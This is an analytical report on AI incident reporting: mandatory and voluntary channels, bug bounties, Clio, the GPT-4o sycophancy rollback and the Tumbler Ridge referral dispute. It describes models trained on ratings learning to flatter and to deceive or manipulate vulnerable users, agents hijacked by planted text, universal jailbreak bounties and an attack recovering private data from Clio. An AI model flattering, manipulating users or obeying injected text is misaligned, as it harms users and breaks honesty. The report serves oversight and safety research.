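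Whistleblowing also serves a different purpose from routine reporting. NASA (2017) states that its aviation reporting system is for learning, not whistleblowing. People often blow the whistle after ordinary channels have failed, so a company that relies on whistleblowing will hear about many problems late.

### The case for compulsory reporting

Companies respond to incentives much as their employees do, which is why the Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing information should not trigger a duty to report. The Forum's agreement limits how members may use shared information. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements, but it gives no examples.

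Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by basing the duty on what a company knows. The New York and Illinois deadlines will work this way, whether or not the developer tells other companies. A company that stayed silent would still have the duty, but a breach would be harder to discover, so some incentive to share less would remain.

A larger weakness of a purely voluntary system is that companies have the least reason to report their worst failures. Jeanmarie would therefore require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but keep near-miss reporting voluntary. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, even the most responsible company will take the blame for harm caused by the least responsible one.

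Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting works. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws that require companies to report cybersecurity incidents to attorneys general. The laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report these breaches even when the thieves had stolen the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

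But companies don't always obey a duty to report. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, also from 2025, found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had recorded, but they had reported only five of the 15. Two of the events they failed to report to states had contributed to patients' deaths. HHS OIG thought confusion about the rules was a likely cause of the missed reports. One hospital did not report an infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but it had developed more than three days after admission.

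HHS OIG found these gaps by reviewing the medical records itself. A state office that sees only the reports AI developers choose to send could not find such gaps. Compulsory reporting therefore works better with clear criteria and occasional checks of the underlying logs. It can also exist alongside confidential reporting, as in aviation, where airlines must report certain accidents and pilots can report lesser events to NASA.

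### Replies, launch dates and low targets

People also stop reporting when nothing seems to come of it. Some railway companies left NASA's system for this reason, and patient safety organisations see little value in the analysis they get back from the national database. NASA publishes a monthly newsletter that retells pilots' reports and is typically read more than 1.5 million times a year. An AI company can directly tell the person who filed a report what severity level it received and what changed as a result.

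Staff have a reason to put off recording incidents when a launch is near. Logging a serious fault three days before a release may delay months of colleagues' work, so an engineer can easily decide that the fault will be simple to fix afterwards. The pressure to wait should be lower if the engineer only has to describe what happened, and someone outside the product team assigns the severity level and decides whether to delay the release.

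Targets for reducing the number of incidents may do even more damage, because staff can meet them by recording less. Administrators in the 2012 hospital study pointed out that a rise in reports could mean either more harm or better reporting. The number of entries in a log is roughly

entries = events × share of events recorded.

Suppose a company has 1,000 events in a year and records 140 of them, or 14%. The next year it cuts events to 800 and persuades staff to record 30%, so the log grows to 240 entries. A manager whose bonus depended on a falling count would lose it even though the company had become safer. If events had risen to 1,200 and staff had recorded only 10%, the log would have shrunk to 120 entries and the manager would have earned the bonus. A better target would be the share of events recorded, which the company could estimate by searching its sessions for triggers.

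## How reports from users and independent researchers are collected and used

People outside an AI company have no duty to report its models' failures, and they often don't know which details an engineer would need.

### What each channel carries

A thumbs-down rating takes a user a second to give and provides almost no information. An engineer can use a good flaw report to reproduce a problem the same day, but the report may take a researcher weeks to prepare. Few people will do that much work, so companies also need reporting channels that require less effort.

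| Channel | What it carries | Who typically uses it | Who typically doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one reply | People using the company's own app | People who didn't notice the error |
| In-product report | A short description, often with the conversation attached | Regular users, especially programmers | People who have given up on the product |
| Support message | An account of what happened, sometimes including later harm | Paying customers | People harmed by someone else's use of the model |
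| Business complaint | A pattern across many sessions, perhaps with the customer's own logs | Companies that build on the model | Those companies' own customers, who complain to them instead |
| Flaw report | Steps to reproduce a weakness and an argument for why it matters | Safety and security researchers | Ordinary users |
| Paid bounty | A flaw report on a subject the company has chosen | Researchers who meet the entry rules | Anyone who has found a different kind of flaw |

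Some companies also use ratings as a reward in training, which can distort the model's behaviour.

Sidhu and colleagues reviewed 11 developers' safety policies and found explicit reporting channels in six. Anthropic has an email address for safety issues, and Microsoft requires its product teams to have a repeatable process for collecting and sorting feedback. The other five developers may have channels that their policies don't mention. Wei and Heim note that a Chinese regulation from August 2023 requires providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems.

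Most of these channels are designed for customers. The owner of the German website that OpenAI's agents hijacked had no conversation to rate and no account to complain about. As agents do more on other people's systems, companies will need a reporting channel that people who aren't customers can find.

Other industries collect reports from several groups. Wei and Heim describe a study which estimated that US reporting systems captured 91% of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had already filed. The US system for reporting harm from medicines uses different forms for different kinds of reporter. An AI company could do the same, since one form wouldn't suit both a worried parent and a security researcher.

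### A report's path through the company

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a child, and it answers with ten times the safe dose. The parent checks the bottle, sees the mistake, presses thumbs-down, sends an in-product report and posts a screenshot online.

When a parent submits a report, the product should automatically attach the time, model version and settings, because the parent won't know them. It should also ask permission to attach the conversation. Somebody has to read the report soon enough to notice if a child has already taken the dose.

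Next, the company should merge duplicates, meaning reports of the same event. The parent has created three records, and 300 strangers may forward the screenshot. But if a second parent gets the same bad advice in a separate conversation, that report is a new occurrence of the flaw and should add to the count. Software that compares only the wording could get both cases wrong. Merging is safer than deleting because a duplicate can contain new information, as the air traffic reports did.

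Staff or a language model then group reports that describe the same problem. For the same dosing error, one user may write "wrong mg", another "this nearly poisoned my son", and a third may complain in Portuguese. A category as broad as "medical error" would mix these reports with hundreds of other complaints, and very narrow categories would separate them from each other.

Once the reports are in groups, the company can compare each group's size with past rates. It can then try to reproduce the fault by running the parent's prompt several hundred times on the same model version. It can also vary the medicine, the child's weight and the language to see how far the problem extends. If the company can't reproduce the fault, the parent may still be right, because the fault may lie in a particular server.

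The company records a confirmed fault in the incident log as one flaw, with a count of its occurrences. Finally, it replies to the parent. The reply encourages further reports and lets the company ask what happened after the conversation ended.

The process depends on reports taking more effort to write than to check, and AI has weakened that assumption. Google froze its bug bounty for open-source software in October 2026. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that technology companies were receiving many poorly researched, AI-generated reports, which made real vulnerabilities harder to identify. Requiring reproduction steps that a program can run automatically would filter out many bad reports from researchers. It would also filter out reports from members of the public, such as parents, so a company needs a less demanding test for them.

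### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators face a similar problem when they compare new reports with old ones. They know how many reports they have received about a medicine, but often not how many people took it. One of their tools is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of reports that mention a particular harm:

PRR = (a ÷ n) ÷ (c ÷ m).

Here a is the number of reports on the new product that mention the harm, and n is the total number of reports on that product. The letters c and m stand for the same two counts for the comparison products.

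Suppose that an AI company has 4,000 reports on a new model, of which 60 mention dangerous doses, and 30,000 reports on earlier models, of which 90 do. The shares are 1.5% and 0.3%, so the ratio is 5. Its 95% confidence interval is about 3.6 to 6.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The example easily meets a common rule of thumb in drug safety, which calls for a closer look when at least three reports mention the problem, the ratio is at least 2 and the difference is statistically significant.

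However, the ratio doesn't show that the new model gives dangerous doses five times as often. If people had 40 million conversations with the new model and 60 million with the earlier ones, both would have produced 1.5 reports of dangerous doses per million conversations. The ratio would then be high only because users of the new model complained less about everything else, perhaps because it is faster.

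Publicity can also inflate the ratio. If 40 of the 60 reports came from people who looked for the fault after reading a news story, removing them would leave 20 out of 3,960, and the ratio would fall to 1.7. Conversely, if an outage at launch added 4,000 unrelated complaints, the ratio would fall to 2.5 even though the number of dangerous doses hadn't changed.

A high ratio is therefore a reason to read the 60 reports and try to reproduce the fault. To estimate how often the fault occurs, the company would have to check a random sample of conversations, including those nobody complained about.

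No AI company is known to use the proportional reporting ratio. Companies need it less than drug regulators do because they know how many conversations each model has had and can calculate reports per million conversations. The ratio would still be a useful second check when overall reporting habits change, for example after a company moves its feedback button.

### Three bugs that users noticed first

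In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

From August 5, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. On August 25, Anthropic introduced a second bug, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or obvious errors into code. A third bug, from the same week, sometimes made a model discard the most probable next word.

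Anthropic's tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still finish a test correctly. At first, staff also struggled to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. They opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

The reports were confusing because users' experiences varied so much. Once someone's request had been routed to the wrong server, their follow-up messages tended to go there too, so some people had a bad session from start to finish while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the failures they needed to reproduce.

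Such a fault can be hard to detect from the total number of complaints. Suppose a misrouted request is ten times as likely as a normal one to lead to a complaint. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, total complaints rise by only about 7%, which could be mistaken for an ordinary busy week. But if each complaint includes a record of how the system routed the request, the company can see that misrouted requests account for about 7.5% of complaints, more than nine times their share of traffic. If 16% of requests are misrouted, total complaints rise to about 2.4 times the normal number, which would be hard to miss.

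Anthropic acknowledges that it had no clear way to connect the complaints to its recent changes. When negative reports rose sharply on August 29, staff didn't immediately link them to that day's traffic change. On September 4, they fixed the routing error, which had begun 30 days earlier.

User reports also helped show how far one bug had spread. On September 4, Anthropic reversed the change that had caused the third bug in Claude Haiku 3.5. Staff then noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and reversed the change in that model on September 12. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public record of the incident, includes a dated update about Opus 3 and a link to the postmortem. These public updates let the company answer thousands of people without writing to each one.

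A similar episode followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes complaints about the company's coding agent to three product changes. One was a bug that made the model forgetful by repeatedly deleting its earlier reasoning. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version.

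Anthropic made another of the changes deliberately, reducing how long the agent thought by default because its tests showed only a slight loss of quality and a large gain in speed. Users disliked the result, and Anthropic reversed the decision after about a month. A better test would not have settled the dispute, because users and Anthropic disagreed about how much quality to give up for speed.

Anthropic says users made the fixes possible by sending reports from inside the product or posting specific examples online. But users could see all of these faults, so these cases are weak evidence that users would catch a model that had hidden its mistake.

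### Clio and its successor

Users also have little reason to report their own misuse, such as using a chatbot to write spam. To find patterns of such misuse, a company has to examine conversations that nobody has reported, preferably without having staff read millions of private chats.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool that Anthropic built for this. It works in five steps:

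1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, while leaving out private details.
2. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones.
3. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group that reveals private information.

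Analysts see the summaries and the size of each group, but not the conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the correct topics with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it omits the third and fifth steps, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated and removed the accounts for coordinated abuse.

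Clio can also reveal errors in other monitors. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score how concerning conversations were, then looked for groups where the scores differed from the results of Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

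Clio is poorly suited to finding rare failures, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear two or three times in a sample of 250,000. If the minimum group size were 50, Clio would discard those cases or absorb them into a larger group about something else. A detailed complaint from one user would be more useful for finding such a fault.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outsiders. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) described in August, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote questions for the tool to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people were delegating work that affects others or is hard to undo. Some of the harm from bad answers would therefore not appear in the logs.

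The pilot also showed that the tool can easily mislead researchers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask the model to identify a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however trivial. The model may also describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Because researchers can't read the conversations, they may not spot such errors. Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groups.

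Anthropic therefore advises against using these groups to measure how often a harm occurs, and recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories instead, including one such as "nothing notable". A company could use the same method to follow up a high proportional reporting ratio. But the pilot excluded data from business customers, so their complaints remain important even when a company has a tool like this.

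Researchers disagree about how well the tool protects privacy. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's results. The team couldn't identify anyone, but it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered medical histories from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted, with almost no false results.

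The two tests assumed different attackers. Anthropic considers this type of attack possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. Annamalai and colleagues reply that publishing results and letting in outside researchers gives attackers more opportunity and motive than the Imperial audit assumed. Their attack shows that several imperfect privacy filters can all fail at once, but it didn't touch the live system or real users, so it doesn't show that anyone's data has leaked.

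### Reporting a flaw without breaking the rules

Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the weakness, and Anthropic commented on how realistic the attack was and listed defences it was exploring. Security researchers call this practice coordinated disclosure. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a disclosure system for AI flaws that covers the contents of reports, legal protection for researchers and coordination between companies.

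A useful flaw report names the product and model version, gives the exact inputs and settings, and explains who the flaw could harm. It should also state how many attempts the researcher made and how many succeeded, because a model may give different answers to the same prompt. A count such as "six times out of 20", rather than "it sometimes fails", lets an engineer judge whether a fix has worked. If the researcher has tested other companies' models, the report should include those results.

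Testing can put the researcher at legal risk. Deliberately provoking harmful answers may violate a company's terms of service, so the company could close the researcher's account. Some kinds of testing might also break laws against hacking. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish or sue people who follow stated rules, such as avoiding other users' data and reporting promptly. Sidhu and colleagues found that Cohere's disclosure policy includes clear protections for legitimate research.

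A company can make this promise only for itself. If a researcher tests whether an AI agent can be tricked while using another firm's website, that firm isn't bound by the promise. OpenAI's safety bounty rules therefore require some tests of agents' connections to outside tools to comply with the third parties' terms.

Coordination matters because similar models often share weaknesses. Annamalai and colleagues argue that their attack could work on comparable tools at other companies. A researcher who finds such a flaw could contact each company separately, but might miss some, and the first company to publish a fix could reveal the flaw to people attacking the others. A central coordinator could accept one report, send it to every affected company and agree on a publication date with them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information about exploitable flaws, but other companies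 may not hear of them.

Publishing details of a flaw early can help attackers, but delaying publication indefinitely removes much of the pressure to fix it. For ordinary software, researchers often allow about 90 days before they publish. That may be too short if a company has to retrain a model, and no deadline will fully protect people who have downloaded a model that its developer can't update.

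### What the safety bounties cover

Bounty programmes pay researchers for finding flaws, but the main ones for safety cover only a small part of what can go wrong. Two of the three programmes below pay for universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get past a model's safeguards across many questions.

| Programme | Main scope | Top reward | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account controls | No figure in the announcement | Public programme |
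| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks, now in GPT-5.6 | $50,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty, as of May 2026 | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | $35,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement |

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public bounty programme for problems that don't count as conventional security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The company's safety and security teams can pass submissions to each other. SecurityWeek reports that the programme runs on Bugcrowd and covers products such as the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex.

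One category covers attacks in which someone plants text that takes control of a user's agent. To qualify, an attack must work at least half the time. This threshold keeps staff from spending time on flukes, but it excludes some serious flaws. An attack that worked only 5% of the time would still hijack about 500 agents if 10,000 read the text.

The parent's report about a dangerous dose would fit none of the main categories. OpenAI may reward reports of other flaws case by case if the flaws lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A dosing error might qualify, but a tendency to encourage unhealthy dependence over several months probably wouldn't, because no single change would fix it.

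General jailbreaks are outside the public programme, but OpenAI handles some of them through private campaigns. OpenAI (2026) made one of these, the Bio Bounty, permanent in July and doubled its top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic offers accepted researchers free access to a version of its latest model with the current safeguards, and pays them according to how detailed and accurate the harmful answers are.

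Larger rewards are available elsewhere. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI increased the maximum reward for exceptional critical findings in its general bug bounty programme. The security company Gray Swan runs a contest with $300,000 in prizes for people who can jailbreak models from several leading companies, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Such a contest can show that one technique works on several companies' models, which a single company's bounty isn't designed to do.

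Sidhu and colleagues list bug bounties at eight of the 11 developers they reviewed, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though their descriptions of Magic and NVIDIA mention ways to disclose vulnerabilities and no payments. Microsoft's bounty is for significant security issues, so a company can have a bounty without paying anyone to report that its model gives dangerous advice.

The confidentiality rule is the most contentious. Participants in Anthropic's programme can't disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Caution is justified because a technique for extracting information about biological weapons might still work on another company's model. But the rule also prevents the researcher from warning that company unless Anthropic agrees. An exception for confidential warnings to other affected developers would reduce this risk without making the technique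 public.

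## When user signals mislead or are not acted on

A thumbs-up shows that somebody liked an answer. Companies can use these ratings as evidence of how well a model is doing. They can also reward the model during training for the kinds of answers people liked, but this makes the ratings less reliable as evidence.

### Why rewarding a model for good ratings distorts them

In reinforcement learning, a developer gives the model a prompt, scores its reply and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The score usually combines several rewards, such as those for accuracy, safety and pleasing users.

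Suppose someone asks a model to comment on a weak business plan. An honest reply earns 0.8 on the developer's main reward and 0.5 on a reward based on user ratings. A flattering reply earns 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the total scores are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The honest reply scores higher when w is below one third. At w = 0.3 it scores 0.71 and the flattering reply scores 0.69, but at w = 0.4 the scores are 0.68 and 0.72, and training then pushes the model towards flattery. Two small changes to the weights could each be harmless alone but together make the flattering reply score higher.

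Once a company has trained a model this way, a rise in thumbs-up ratings is no longer good evidence of better quality, because the training was meant to raise ratings and would do so whether the answers became better or only more pleasing. Keeping some ratings out of training wouldn't help much, because they would still measure whether users were pleased. The company would learn more from other evidence, such as experts' grades against a written standard.

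### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o shows how this can happen in a real product. The company began releasing it on April 24, 2025 and finished the next day, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests.

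The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the results of OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test comparing the new version with the old one, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges A/B tests by measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product. Since the update rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, a good result on that measure was weak evidence that the model had improved.

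The only unfavourable signal came from the experienced staff who talk to each new OpenAI model before launch. Some of them said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company gave the favourable numbers more weight than the staff's vague unease and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

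Before deciding whether to launch, OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples of what felt wrong and written a quick test based on their answers, which might have taken only a few days. The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, though, and a company that held back every update whose tone somebody disliked would release very few.

After the launch, OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback, which had helped mislead OpenAI before the launch, also helped reveal the problem afterwards. One likely reason is that users were now describing in words what the model had done, which a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't show.

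### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It did not mention the testers' doubts or the decision to launch despite them, which OpenAI described in a second, longer account on May 2. Anyone who read only the first account would have taken the episode for a training error, but it was also a failure to act on a warning.

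OpenAI promised several changes across the two accounts:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception and unreliability, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before release.
- It would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.
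- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise about long-term satisfaction is an improvement, but it doesn't solve the problem, because someone who has come to depend on a flattering model may be satisfied with it for years.

OpenAI's newer tests, which replay recent conversations, could reveal a shift towards flattery that artificial prompts miss. Outsiders find it harder to check whether OpenAI now blocks launches when its testers are uneasy, because they see only the models it releases. OpenAI could make this easier by publishing how many launches it has delayed over behaviour, and whether a test score or a person's judgement led to each delay.

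### An experiment with simulated users

About five months before the GPT-4o update, researchers had demonstrated the danger of rewarding models for positive user feedback. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings that resembled practical uses. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception to get good ratings.

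Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

Ratings can favour this strategy. Suppose 60% of all users approve of an honest reply, while 90% of vulnerable users approve of a manipulative one, but only 40% of the others do because they find it off-putting.

| Strategy | Approval from the vulnerable 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Overall approval |
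|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Manipulative with everyone | 90% | 40% | 41% |
| Manipulative only with vulnerable users | 90% | 60% | 60.6% |

Manipulating everyone lowers the overall rating, so training would discourage it. Manipulating only the vulnerable users raises the rating by 0.6 percentage points, which a company would probably read as a slight improvement. A reviewer who checked 100 random conversations would see about two with vulnerable users and would have a 13% chance of seeing none.

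Williams and Carroll also tried continued safety training and using another language model to filter out bad answers during training. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, so a company can't rely on either to make ratings safe to use as a reward.

The experiment shows that models can learn to target vulnerable people. It can't show how often commercial models do so, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. Commercial developers also use many other rewards, which may limit manipulation as OpenAI's main reward had limited sycophancy. The GPT-4o update seems to have flattered people widely, which helps explain why the problem became obvious within days. If it had flattered only one user in 50, far fewer people would have complained, and OpenAI might have mistaken their complaints for the usual variation in feedback.

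A model can also become less honest without any reward for ratings, as the models that researchers tuned to sound warm did.

### The people who don't complain

User ratings come from an unrepresentative group, even if a company never trains on them. People choose whether to give feedback, and that choice often depends on how the model responded to them. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias.

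Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether to quit their jobs for a plan that is very unlikely to work. A cautious model advises most of them against it, and 200 press thumbs-down. A more agreeable model encourages them, and only 20 press thumbs-down. Thumbs-down ratings have fallen by 90%, but the advice has become much worse. Many of the people it harms won't know for months that it was bad, and by then few will return to rate the conversation.

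Users deceived by a model have no reason to complain until they discover the deception. Users who depend on the model emotionally may see nothing wrong, and may complain only when the company corrects the model's behaviour. Others stop using the product instead of complaining. A company that receives fewer complaints for these reasons could easily conclude that its model has improved.

Ratings also leave out people who don't use the product. If a chatbot encourages a user's false belief that a neighbour is spying on them, the neighbour may not know that a chatbot is involved.

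A company can correct for some of this by studying conversations that nobody has rated, with the privacy protections that tools such as Anthropic's provide. It could also contact a random sample of users a month after they asked for important advice, including those who pressed thumbs-up, and ask what happened. But this would miss some of the worst cases, because people who have been seriously harmed are among the least likely to reply.

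### Delusional conversations in 2025

Some ChatGPT users became caught up in conversations in which the chatbot encouraged delusional beliefs. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o episode responded to a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill about chatbot answers that sent people "spiraling".

Ratings are poorly suited to catching this kind of harm because each one applies to a single reply. A delusion may grow over weeks of conversation in which each reply seems kind on its own, and the user may rate every reply highly.

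Before the April launch, OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects a user's feelings or views back at them. But this research was not yet part of the launch process, so it produced no test that could have stopped the update. OpenAI also admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions messages from users about delusional conversations, so they don't show when the company first received such messages, who read them, or whether anyone with the authority to delay a launch heard about them. If staff treated the messages as ordinary support requests, each would have looked like one person's private crisis, and only someone who compared them would have seen a fault in the model.

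A year later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several. It said it had improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise subtle warning signs in such cases.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's own monitors had flagged the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, which none of the victims could have reported.

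The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported that the shooter had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. An automated system flagged the posts, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to tell Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

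O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. Reviewers had considered whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not identify the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for a referral required. OpenAI had therefore detected the warning and had people review it, and the dispute is about what it should have done next.

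The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it missed the shooter's second account, which the company found only after the shooter's name became public. A ban can also make a case look closed when the person is as dangerous as before.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Local police already knew the shooter. They had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, according to The Wall Street Journal. A report from OpenAI might have given them a reason to return, or they might have decided it added little to what they knew.

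O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account. The letter says that OpenAI began working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so some of the changes may have come before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in use by then, applying them to accounts OpenAI had previously banned might have alerted the police to this one in time.

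The letter doesn't mention any such check. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Any company that lowers a threshold should reassess its flagged messages in the same way, without waiting for a minister to ask. The company has already found the cases, so the extra work is modest.

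### The dispute over who decided

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. Altman apologised to the town that month, writing that "an apology is necessary", as Fortune (2026) reported. In September, people who had been at the school filed another 30 complaints.

The plaintiffs' main new allegation, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), is that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them. One complaint makes part of this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something plaintiffs believe but don't know at first hand.

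Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs had taken part in the original decision. He denied that public relations had played any role, and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. Neither side disputes that OpenAI reviewed the account, banned it and did not tell the police.

Outsiders will soon be able to judge part of the case. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province also sued. On December 5, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that a California judge had ordered the conversations made public.

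The conversations should show how clear the warning was, but not who decided against a referral or why. The court would need OpenAI's internal records from June 2025 to establish that, and they will be enough only if somebody wrote down the recommendation, the decision and the reasons at the time.

### The case against reporting users too readily

OpenAI typically referred only 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of another Wall Street Journal report. Some staff wanted more referrals, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

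Many users side with the legal team against reporting conversations to the police. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might report threatening ones, people were "incensed", Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism. OpenAI has also argued that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

Very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. No company has published figures on its referrals, so suppose that reviewers see 10,000 worrying accounts a year and that ten belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, the reviewers refer 30 accounts to the police, including two of the ten. Under a looser rule, they refer 2,000, including eight. The looser rule finds six more attackers, but it also sends the police to 1,964 more people who would not have hurt anyone, or more than 300 for each additional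 attacker. Whether the looser rule is worthwhile depends on how often the police could stop an attack and how their visits affect everyone else.

Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that low thresholds for police reporting could expose users to investigations "or worse". Geist also fears that a duty to report would spread to email, text messages and stored documents, and companies would end up monitoring almost everything people write.

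An opinion article in The Tyee (2026) adds that people confide in chatbots because the conversation feels private. The most vulnerable people may stop talking about their distress if they think a company may call the police. The article acknowledges that nobody has studied this effect. If it is large, companies could also find fewer attackers than expected under a looser rule, because some would stop revealing their plans.

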